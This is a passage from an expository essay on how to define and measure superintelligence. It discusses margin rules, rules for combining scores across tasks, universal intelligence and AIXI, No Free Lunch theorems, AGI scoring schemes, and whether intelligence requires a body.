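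Bostrom judges collectives by their joint performance, so in practice we can test whether a set of services qualifies by checking who coordinates them. If a user can hand over a large job, such as getting a new medicine approved, and the services divide it up and return the finished result, the set performs like one very capable machine. But part of the performance belongs to a human project manager if that person has to choose the services and fill the gaps between them.

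Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert-level in theory but thought it might be only competent in practice, because most users couldn't write instructions that brought out its best work. Some people even sold good instructions. A test in which a specialist writes the instructions therefore measures the specialist's skill as well as the machine's.

### Putting a number on "greatly"

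Few definitions say how large the lead must be. Genewein and colleagues ask for a factor of ten in speed. One of the clearest other attempts comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, who published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In their forecasts, a superintelligence's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. They define a narrower milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, in the same way, using the best and the median researcher at a leading AI company.

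This rule usefully adjusts to the field. The machine needs an enormous lead in fields like mathematics, where the best professionals are far better than ordinary ones, but only a small lead where training makes everybody about equally good. But the rule also needs a scale for measuring twice the gap.

Suppose that on a test marked out of 100, the median professional scores 50, the best person 80, a team of experts 88 and the machine 84. The machine beats the median professional and the best person but loses to the team. The best person leads the median by 30 points, so the rule requires the machine to lead the best person by twice that, which means scoring 140. No machine can do that on this test, however capable it is.

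Real tests run into the same ceiling. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a forum post, reports that AI systems got full marks, 42 out of 42, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. As the post says, such a score only sets a lower limit on their ability. (The contestants are also teenagers, so full marks wouldn't show a lead over the best mathematicians.)

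A scale without a top avoids this, and time is the simplest. Suppose the median professional needs 30 hours for a job, the best person needs 10, and both do it equally well. If the machine's lead over the best person must be twice the best person's lead over the median, the leads have to be measured as ratios. The best person is three times as fast as the median, so doubling that lead means applying the factor of three twice. The machine must then be nine times as fast as the best person and finish in about 67 minutes. Subtracting hours doesn't work, because doubling the 20-hour gap would require the machine to finish 30 hours before it started.

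Doubling the gap in jobs per hour instead would give the machine over four hours. Both are fair readings of "twice the gap", so a definition has to choose one. Cost works the same way, with dollars in place of hours. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed alongside correctness, because a system that fixes a programming error in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. They also caution that speed depends partly on hardware and networks, and it is weak evidence of whether the machine can do anything that people can't.

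For quality, it is often best to have the competitors face each other and calculate ratings from the results. Chess uses the Elo system, in which a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much. Suppose the median professional is rated 2,500 and the best person 2,850, a gap of 350. To lead the best person by twice that gap, the machine needs a rating of 2,850 + 700 = 3,550. Over a hundred games, the best person should score about 88 points against the median professional, and the machine about 98 against the best person.

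Ratings can also be used outside games, by having judges pick the better of two business plans or two translations without knowing who produced which. If the machine wins every time, its lead could be any size above some minimum. *What AI scores* suggests comparing AI systems with each other from that point on. If system A always beats people, system B usually beats A and system C usually beats B, the ratings can continue upwards, but they then depend on contests without human competitors.

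Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has offered a candidate definition of superintelligence that uses jobs instead of scores. The system would have to be better than any person, even one with help from AI, at being President of the United States, running a major company or leading a very large laboratory. He gave this definition in December 2025 in Big Technology Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2025), and Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes it. Three months earlier, as Fortune (2025) reported, he had predicted that by 2030 there would be models that do things "that we ourselves cannot do". That is a weaker standard, which chess programs have met for decades.

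Altman's test is in one way easier than beating an organisation. A machine that ran a company would have the company's staff, just as a human head does, so it would only have to be better than the person at the top. Altman also doesn't ask for a large margin. His test is demanding because the human gets help, and how demanding it is depends on the kind of help.

A person who may consult the machine being tested can match it by accepting all of its decisions. The machine could then outperform only people who overrule it and make things worse, so the test comes close to the "human obsolescence" definition. If the person may use only other AI systems, the definition has to name them. Otherwise the standard rises whenever a better assistant comes out, and a machine that passes one year could fail the next without having changed. Morris and colleagues would choose the comparison based on the purpose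 of the test. To find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is who would otherwise be driving.

OpenAI has kept this part of the definition. Its April 2026 policy report describes superintelligent systems as able to outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI assistance, according to a short news summary, *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026). The summary doesn't mention the three jobs, and without them the definition no longer specifies which tasks count.

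Performance in these jobs is hard to test. A country has one president at a time, and nobody can run the same four years twice to see whether someone else would have done better. But an owner of 200 similar shops could put the machine in charge of 100 of them, chosen at random, and give the rest to good managers with the best assistants on the market. After three years, the owner could compare profits and staff turnover to see which did better, but the result would apply only to running shops.

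## Combining results across tasks, and whether anything can be best at everything

A machine that ran shops better than good human managers would outperform humans in one field. A claim of superintelligence covers many fields, and a machine may be far ahead of humans in some and behind in others. Judging the claim therefore requires a rule for combining the results into one verdict.

### Averages, dominance and jagged profiles

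Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics, 95 in translation and 20 in planning long projects, while a human professional scores 60 in each. If the three tasks count equally, the machine averages 70 and the human 60. If planning counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, the machine's average drops to 50 and the human's stays at 60. The human is ahead whenever planning counts for more than about 47%.

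Neither dominates the other, because each is worse at some task. When one competitor does dominate, there is no need to argue about weights, because it at least ties under all of them. An average is useful only when neither dominates, but then the verdict depends on how much the judge values planning.

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has the same difficulty. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that nearly everyone agrees on discarding an option if another dominates it across all possible situations. Choosing among the remaining options is harder. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that situations with a best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting".

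A weighted average is only one of several reasonable rules that theorists have proposed for such cases. Maximin compares the worst results. Under minimax regret, we measure how far each option falls short of the best available one in each situation, then pick the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If we treat the three subjects as situations, the machine's largest shortfall is 40 points, in planning, and the human's is 35. The human wins narrowly, but would lose if the machine's planning score rose to 30. Another rule uses the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. A very low score reduces it more than it reduces an ordinary average.

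| Rule | Machine | Human | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 70 | 60 | machine |
| Average, planning at 60% | 50 | 60 | human |
| Worst score | 20 | 60 | human |
| Largest shortfall (lower is better) | 40 | 35 | human |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 56.5 | 60 | human |
| Subjects at 90 or above | 2 | 0 | machine |

Bostrom's "virtually all domains" standard sets no limit on how bad a machine may be in the few domains where it lags. A machine could meet it by being far ahead of humans in 98 domains out of 100, even if the other two were planning and noticing its own mistakes, and it was hopeless at both.

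The machine in the example has a jagged profile, with scores far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Genewein and colleagues think AI may well keep developing this unevenly, and they expect that the first system to reach median human level on most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman at many of them. If planning is the last subject to improve, the machine will first dominate the human when it scores something like 95, 95 and 61, an average of about 84. A judge who insists on dominance avoids calling a lopsided machine superintelligent, but recognizes later than other judges that it has become very capable.

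The machine's profile looks jagged only because we measure it against people. If we set the machine's score to 100 in every subject, the human scores become 63, 63 and 300, and the human profile looks jagged instead.

### Scoring an agent on every computable task

One way to avoid disputes over which tasks to include is to include all of them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines a score that covers every task that can be written as a computer program.

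In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. For example, the environment might toss two coins each round and pay a dollar if the agent guesses the number of heads. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so the agent should always guess one. A cleverer agent would also keep count of the results and change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

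The score, which they call universal intelligence, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ in a set E.

- π is the agent. It can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far, including a person at a keyboard.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a program can describe, chance included, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
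- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.

Three environments with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A generalist with expected rewards of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 scores about 0.31. A specialist with expected rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and a perfect 1.0 scores about 0.07, because its perfect reward comes in the environment with the least weight. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score. They rank it below a simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

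The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, if an intelligence test has a question about which number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

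AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K in general. Even if one could, working through every future would take far too long.

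Even AIXI doesn't come first in every environment, and a game that Legg and Hutter describe helps to explain why. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Players who answer yes get the note, so after twelve notes any sensible player will keep saying yes. But this questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to work given what you know, even though that choice will sometimes fail.

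Prior knowledge also matters more than the score reflects. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, since it would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's self-driving system would drive better, but it would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. A fairer comparison would let AIXI learn from the same data first. Genewein and colleagues say that even then a specialised algorithm could do better on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI would eventually overtake it as the set grew broader.

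A more basic drawback for judging superintelligence is that a machine could beat every human on this score and still be worse at most of the things people want done. Most of the weight lies on environments with very short programs, such as one that rewards the agent for alternating between two buttons. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well a human would score, because so much of the brain is set up to process what human senses deliver.

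### How the score depends on its weights

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching to another reference machine changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator program of that length can convert one machine's programs into the other's. This makes little difference in pure prediction, because someone who predicts a sequence by Occam's razor makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes.

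For agents that act, the choice of reference machine can largely determine the scores, as Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing forever, and show that some reference machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999. Every agent that starts with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. Whoever sets up the test can also pick the winning action so that a given version of AIXI gets it wrong. A similar construction brings the policy of doing nothing arbitrarily close to the top score.

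AIXI itself can go wrong in this way if someone builds it on a bad reference machine. Suppose the machine gives most of its weight to a world where any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. AIXI will stick to the routine as long as it yields a tolerable reward, so it never learns that the penalty doesn't exist.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent ones as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their examples use unnatural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Even a short translator can change the weights a lot, since ten bits are enough to multiply a weight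 by 1,024.

Dominitz and Manski object to the weights for a different reason. They doubt that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and say they know of no serious foundation for believing it. "Simplicity" is also vague, and people differ enormously in what they find simple. In nature the simple and the complex exist side by side, since particles make up planets and cells make up mammals. Machine-learning researchers have good reasons to prefer simple models, which take less computation and often predict new data better. But those reasons don't justify giving extra weight to simple worlds, as Legg and Hutter do.

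Part of the preference for simplicity is unavoidable. There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so weights with a finite total must eventually shrink as programs get longer, though they don't have to halve with each added bit. Dominitz and Manski also point out that the formula is a weighted average of a kind long used in decision theory, which doesn't rank averaging above maximin or minimax regret. So even when every task is included, someone still has to choose the weights. They do this by choosing a reference machine instead of deciding how much planning counts, which makes the choice harder to see.

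### The No Free Lunch theorem

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent, not even AIXI, can dominate another across every computable task, even if the other agent does nothing. Dominance therefore can't replace weighting the tasks as a way to compare agents. Their proof takes any two agents and finds a point where they act differently. It then constructs an environment that leads to that point and, from then on, gives full reward to an agent that acted as the weaker one does and nothing to the other, so the stronger agent loses there. Ben, who always drinks the opposite of what the machine announces, is an environment of this sort.

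Weighting all tasks equally doesn't help either. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) covers search methods, which look for good solutions by trying candidates one at a time. It shows that all such methods have the same average performance over all possible problems, weighted equally, so a method that does better than others on one class of problems does worse on the rest.

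The smallest case has two boxes, A and B, each containing a 0 or a 1. You may open one box, and you want to find a 1.

| In A | In B | Opening A finds a 1 | Opening B finds a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

Each choice succeeds in two of the four cases, so neither is better. If box A is never worse than box B, the second row is ruled out. Opening A then succeeds in two of the remaining three cases and opening B in only one, so a single fact about the world can make one method twice as good as the other.

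Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when the methods tie. They tie if all the problems in the set are equally likely and the set stays the same when you shuffle the contents of the boxes in every possible way. The full set of four cases has this property, but the set of three doesn't, because swapping the boxes in the third row gives the second row, which is missing. Such sets quickly become rare as boxes are added. With two boxes, 7 of the 15 possible sets have the property. With three boxes it is 15 out of 255, and with four boxes 31 out of 65,535, or about one in 2,000. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to have it.

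An average over all possible problems is mostly an average over noise. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 0s and 1s have a description more than ten digits shorter than the string itself, so nearly all of them have no usable pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems we care about share a good deal of structure, and that neural networks suit this structure well. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that the tie between algorithms disappears once simpler problems get more weight, although a computer can only approach in the limit the algorithms that do well on all structured problems in that proof.

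But Wolpert insists in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that you need to know which structure the world has, not just that it has some. If box B were the one that is never worse, always opening A would succeed only a third of the time. Someone who thinks the two worlds equally likely and can't find out more will again succeed half the time.

You can do well in either world if you can learn which one you are in. If you play many rounds in the same world and see what was in both boxes after each choice, the contents will differ in a third of the rounds and reveal which box is favoured. After ten rounds, there is a 98% chance that you know. From then on you succeed two thirds of the time in either world, whereas the player who always opens A succeeds two thirds of the time in one world and only a third of the time in the other. You lose this advantage if all four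 cases are equally likely, and you do worse than a guesser if somebody moves the better box whenever you have worked out where it is.

The theorem therefore rules out a machine that beats humans on average over all logically possible problems, weighted equally, but it allows one that beats them at everything people care about. Such a machine would have to do worse than humans on some other problems, but these could all be problems that nobody has or ever will have, such as patternless tables of numbers.

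### Is human intelligence general?

The theorem also comes up in a public dispute about whether people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says they don't. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that evolution made people good at what helped them survive, and that people mistake this range of skills for generality because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Chess seems harder than walking to us, but it is easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it isn't difficult to write a program that plays much better. On this view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

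Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in all computable environments. Hassabis uses general intelligence to mean the ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains can do this and called them "extremely general". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind, because even if the brain could in principle compute anything, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

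Both standards are too extreme to settle much. A home computer from 1985 could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, and a program that simply tried every possible rule in turn would eventually learn a great deal. So Hassabis's description may be true of brains without telling us what is special about them. Any finite system will only ever manage a "tiny sliver" of all possible problems, since nearly all of them have no pattern, so by that measure no superintelligence could be general either.

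The chess example shows that people play at a low level compared with machines, but level is different from breadth. Carlsen could also have learned medicine or plumbing, and the program that beats him could not. The disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about which of these facts the word "general" should describe. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural.

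Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different target, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also do tasks that humans lack the skill for. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. Suppose one system scores 95 in contract law today and can't learn anything else, while another scores 40 today and 97 after a week of training. A test of adaptability would rank the second system higher, even though the first performs better today.

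A definition like this suits a world in which the important tasks keep changing, but it doesn't say who decides what is important. Bostrom's "domains of interest" has the same problem. The paper also criticises OpenAI's definition of AGI as impossible to assess, because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks. Anyone who tests adaptability has much the same problem, since they have to choose which new tasks to teach and how long to allow for learning them.

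Goldfeder and colleagues argue against generality partly on the grounds that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. They present this as another way of framing the No Free Lunch theorem, but it is an argument about dividing a limited resource, and it assumes that the shares are roughly equal. A system could instead use half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the one after that, and so on. Each task would get a fixed share above zero, and the total would not exceed the energy available. The argument does show that a broad system has less energy for each task than a specialist with the same resources. Whether it performs worse depends on how much the tasks have in common, because what it learns from one may help with another.

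### Three scoring schemes and what each would miss

Practical schemes give up on covering all computable tasks and make the choice of tasks and weights openly.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides cognition into ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each is worth 10%, and a system gets full marks in an ability by matching a well-educated adult. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in storing long-term memories. The individual scores are more informative than the total, because a system with full marks in everything except long-term memory would score 90% but couldn't remember the previous day's work. The scheme also can't detect superintelligence, because a system that reasons far better than a well-educated adult gets the same 10% for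 reasoning as one that only matches the adult.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) is modelled on the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they could use. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on each of ten axes, including planning, memory, embodiment and the economic value of its output. For generality, the tester sorts tasks into families and sets a pass mark for each. The raw score is the fraction of families in which the system's average reaches the pass mark.

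If the pass mark is 50, the machine with scores of 95, 95 and 20 passes two families out of three, or 67%. It would get the same result with 51, 51 and 49, so the formula doesn't measure how far the machine is above or below the mark. The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the tasks. If the tester splits mathematics into four families (algebra, geometry, statistics and calculus) and the machine passes them all, its result rises to five out of six, or 83%, even though its abilities haven't changed.

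Chojecki combines the ten axes with a weighted geometric mean, so that a system can't make up for a severe weakness as easily as it could with an ordinary average. If any axis with a positive weight is at zero, the overall score is zero, whatever the other nine are. Even a capable system can get a zero on an axis, because each axis starts at a baseline that may already be a well-tuned language model. A brilliant system with no body could therefore score zero overall because of the embodiment axis, unless the tester adjusts the formula. Each axis also has a top, such as the performance of an expert team, and performance beyond it doesn't raise the score.

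Other tests are based on Kolmogorov complexity. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to make the universal score something testers could estimate, and noted that this isn't straightforward because nobody can compute the score exactly. José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, is simpler. Test-takers fill in missing letters in sequences, and each question is graded by a version of complexity that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. For example, m follows a, d, g, j in a question of complexity 9. In a question of complexity 12, g follows a, a, z, c, y, e, x because two sequences alternate. The test only uses questions with one clearly simplest answer, so the choice of reference machine matters less. In SuperARC, a newer complexity-based test from Hector Zenil's team, test-takers have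 to produce short programs that generate a sequence.

The C-Test has no upper limit in principle, since there are always more complex sequences, and people have taken it with sensible results. But the test-taker only watches and predicts, and Legg and Hutter object that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". A program written only for letter puzzles might also beat every human at them and be useless for anything else, as Deep Blue was outside chess.

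| Scheme | How it combines results | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | adds ten abilities, 10% each | any lead over an educated adult; in the total, a missing ability |
| Chojecki, generality | share of task families passed | how far the system is above or below the pass mark |
| Chojecki, whole scale | weighted geometric mean of ten axes | strengths, if one axis is at zero |
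| C-Test | grades puzzles by complexity | acting, planning and everything that isn't a sequence |

None of these schemes would establish superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A judge who has to write a rule could combine their useful parts by requiring a wide lead in at least 95 of 100 named domains and at least median adult performance in every domain. The second condition excludes the machine that can't plan, but doesn't require dominance. Anyone who still wants an average can publish the separate scores and the range of weights for which the conclusion holds. For the machine that scores 95, 95 and 20, with equal weights for the other two subjects, the claim would be that it beats the professional on average if planning counts for less than 47% of the total.

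## Deciding whether a machine needs a body to be intelligent

Chojecki's scale gives a machine marks for having a body. In a 1948 report called *Intelligent Machinery*, the British mathematician Alan Turing considered building a machine with a body and decided against it. He wrote that one way to build a thinking machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and an electronic brain. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, where it would endanger the public, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to succeed, but far too slow and impractical. He chose to work on a brain with at most sight, speech and hearing.

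He then listed games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics as subjects that such a brain might study. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive, but it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible. He was too cautious about this, since language models have learned many languages from text alone.

Two years later, Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing hides what the machine looks like, and he saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. At the end of the paper, though, he suggested two ways to start: teach the machine something abstract, such as chess, or buy it the best sense organs available and teach it English as one would teach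 a child. He didn't know which was right and wanted people to try both.

### Three claims about bodies

Someone who says that intelligence needs a body may be making any of three claims:

- Learning: a machine can't become intelligent without a body, because it can't find out enough about the world.
- Thinking: a body is part of what intelligence is, so nothing without a body really thinks.
- Acting: a machine needs a body to do things in the physical world.

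Needing a body to learn, needing one to act and needing one to understand are different things. A pianist who loses both hands may have needed them to learn music, and she needs them to play, but she still understands a score when she reads one. Similarly, a highly intelligent machine may be unable to lift a box, so whether a machine needs a body to act has no bearing on whether it is intelligent.

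If learning requires a body, a machine that has never had one should fail the tests, which we can check. But if thinking requires a body, such a machine could pass every test and still not be thinking.

### The case for a body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that everyday competence doesn't consist of facts and rules, which AI researchers were then writing down for their programs to follow. In the introduction to a later edition, he gave the example that knowing what a chair is involves knowing how to sit on one. That draws on how bodies bend and get tired, on tables and floors, and on what people do at dinners and lectures. A programmer could try to write all this down, but the program would then need rules to pick out the facts that matter in a given moment, and more rules for applying those rules. In Dreyfus's view, people avoid this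 regress because their bodies and skills make the relevant things stand out without any rule.

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that moving around and reacting to the world is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once an animal can do that. He inferred this from evolution, since life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, while people have been writing for only about 5,000 years. His robots had no central model of their surroundings, and he found that such a robot does better to look at the world again than to consult a description of it. One layer of control kept the robot away from obstacles, another sent it off in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third made it head for distant places.

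His argument gives the order in which animals acquired these abilities. A machine might acquire them in a different order, and a computer beat the world chess champion when robots still had trouble crossing a cluttered room.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. You could look up entries forever without finding out what any of them refers to. Harnad's solution is to connect some basic symbols to the senses and define other symbols in terms of those. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra the first time she sees one. On Harnad's account, a learner therefore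 needs enough direct experience to build on, but not experience of everything a word refers to.

### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher Chalmers (2024) argues against the claim that nothing can think unless it can sense or once could. He counts the feeling of one's own limbs as a sense, so his argument also covers theories that tie thought to the body. Aristotle and Aquinas held that humans can't think without senses, but they made an exception for angels. This exception matters here because a claim about all possible thinkers has to cover machines as well as people.

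Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images. In a classic example from the eleventh century, the philosopher Ibn Sina imagined a man created fully grown, floating in still air with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so they don't touch. Ibn Sina held that the man would still know that he exists. But the man has eyes and could use them, so Chalmers turns to an AI system that has no senses and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and in time it proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers takes the fact that we can imagine such a system without obvious contradiction as a reason to believe it is possible, unless somebody finds a hidden obstacle.

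He considers several theories that might supply one, such as the theory that all concepts come from the senses or that all thinking involves bodily movement. He finds these theories plausible only in weaker versions that cover some thoughts rather than all. The concept "red" probably has a sensory part, but it is hard to see why "two" should. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, jokes that an alien who read the research on embodied meaning would think people mostly say things like "Bob kicked you the ball". A theory that explains words for physical actions, such as "kick", may not explain abstract words such as "mortgage".

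Chalmers doubts that a pure thinker could fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or know how to ride a bicycle. It might understand space only as mathematics, and it couldn't think about "this cup", because it would never have a cup in front of it.

The argument is weaker on how thinking develops. Chalmers concedes that a human with no working senses from birth would very likely never develop thought. Being able to imagine a machine also doesn't show that anyone can build it. Chalmers allows that scientists might discover some bodily process behind all human thinking, in which case a machine without that process would be doing something else, which he calls "schminking". But he argues that such a machine would be on a par with a person who thinks.

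Someone judging whether a machine is superintelligent can accept this reply without taking a side on the philosophy. A machine that writes better proofs and contracts than we do can still meet Bostrom's definition, even if it schminks rather than thinks. The claim that thinking requires a body therefore counts against a machine's superintelligence only if lacking a body makes the machine worse at something.

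### Grounding at second hand

The claim about learning predicts this kind of weakness. One reply is that machines can get their grounding from people who have bodies. Most of us have never met Barack Obama, but we can think about him because our use of his name goes back, through newspapers and conversations, to people who have. Chalmers argues that a system able to take in language could think about Obama or water in the same way.

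He also cites work in which the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and others found that models trained on text about colours and directions arrange these concepts in nearly the same way as models that have also seen images. Other research suggests that a text model needs only brief extra training before it can control actions using what it has learned. If so, text supplies much of the background that Dreyfus thought only a body could give.

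People born blind provide a human comparison. The philosopher John Locke supposed that such a person could memorise facts about colour but never understand it. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested this in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). The blind adults were less likely than the sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas to be the same colour, and two stop signs as well, because a stop sign's colour has a purpose. Both thought two cars could easily differ, and they gave similar explanations. The blind adults had apparently picked up this understanding from language better than they had picked up the facts.

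Blind people have other senses and a body that moves, so this result shows that people can do without one sense but is weak evidence about whether they could do without all of them. Helen Keller, the deaf and blind writer whom Turing cited as proof that a pupil doesn't need every sense, learned language through touch.

In a simulated world, a machine can act and see what happens, which it can't do with text and photographs. In a simulated kitchen, it could drop a thousand cups and learn which surfaces break them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if developers run out of good human-made data, they could turn to data from interaction, both in simulations and in the real world. But the machine will also learn the simulation's mistakes. If the simulated cups survive falls that would break real ones, it will be careless with real cups until it gets feedback from handling them.

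### What models recover about human concepts

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how closely language models' concepts resemble people's. They asked four models to rate about 4,400 English words, such as "flower" and "justice", on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how exciting or pleasant a word is, don't involve a particular sense or movement. Six cover the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five cover movements of different parts of the body. The researchers compared the ratings with those from two earlier studies, of 829 and 3,500 people. The models initially responded that they had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" do.

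For each scale, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. If they found no evidence that it did, we can say the model matched people on that scale.

| Model | Trained on | General scales matched | Sense scales matched | Movement scales matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | text | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
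| Gemini | text and images | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| All four | | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The totals support the paper's title, but GPT-4's results complicate it. On touch and on movements of the hand and arm, GPT-4 agreed with individual people better than they agreed with each other, although it has never touched anything and has no hands. (This is easier than it sounds. Two people both have quirks that lower their agreement, whereas a model can give the typical answer every time.)

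Xu and colleagues think that images helped GPT-4. It improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely tied to vision, and how closely a scale is tied to vision accounts for about 70% of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounts for only 26%. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and the companies keep most of the details secret. DeepSeek-V3, a later model that learned from text, did about as well as GPT-4. This suggests that better training on text can bring much the same improvement, though the researchers interpret the result as further evidence that models still have difficulty with the senses and movement.

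The four main models all date from 2023, and rating words is a narrow test. A system that misjudges how much people use their torso when they deal with flowers could still be excellent at botany, though it might give poor advice about gardening with a bad back.

Learning from text alone also takes a great deal of text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. Children manage with vastly less, so having a body may make learning much more efficient, even if it isn't necessary. In the BabyLM competition, researchers train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, and some have added images to make up the difference. According to *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), most entries with images haven't beaten the baselines, and training on captioned images has sometimes made a model's language worse. But captioned images leave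 out much of a child's experience, such as choosing where to look, picking things up and getting answers from adults.

### The same model with and without pictures

A fairer test varies only whether a model receives pictures. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained six pairs of models from scratch, each pair a different size. Both models in a pair read the same text in the same order, including the text that came with pictures, but one received the pictures and the other blank filler in their place. The largest models used three billion parameters at each step and trained on about 325 billion tokens, the small pieces into which text and images are divided.

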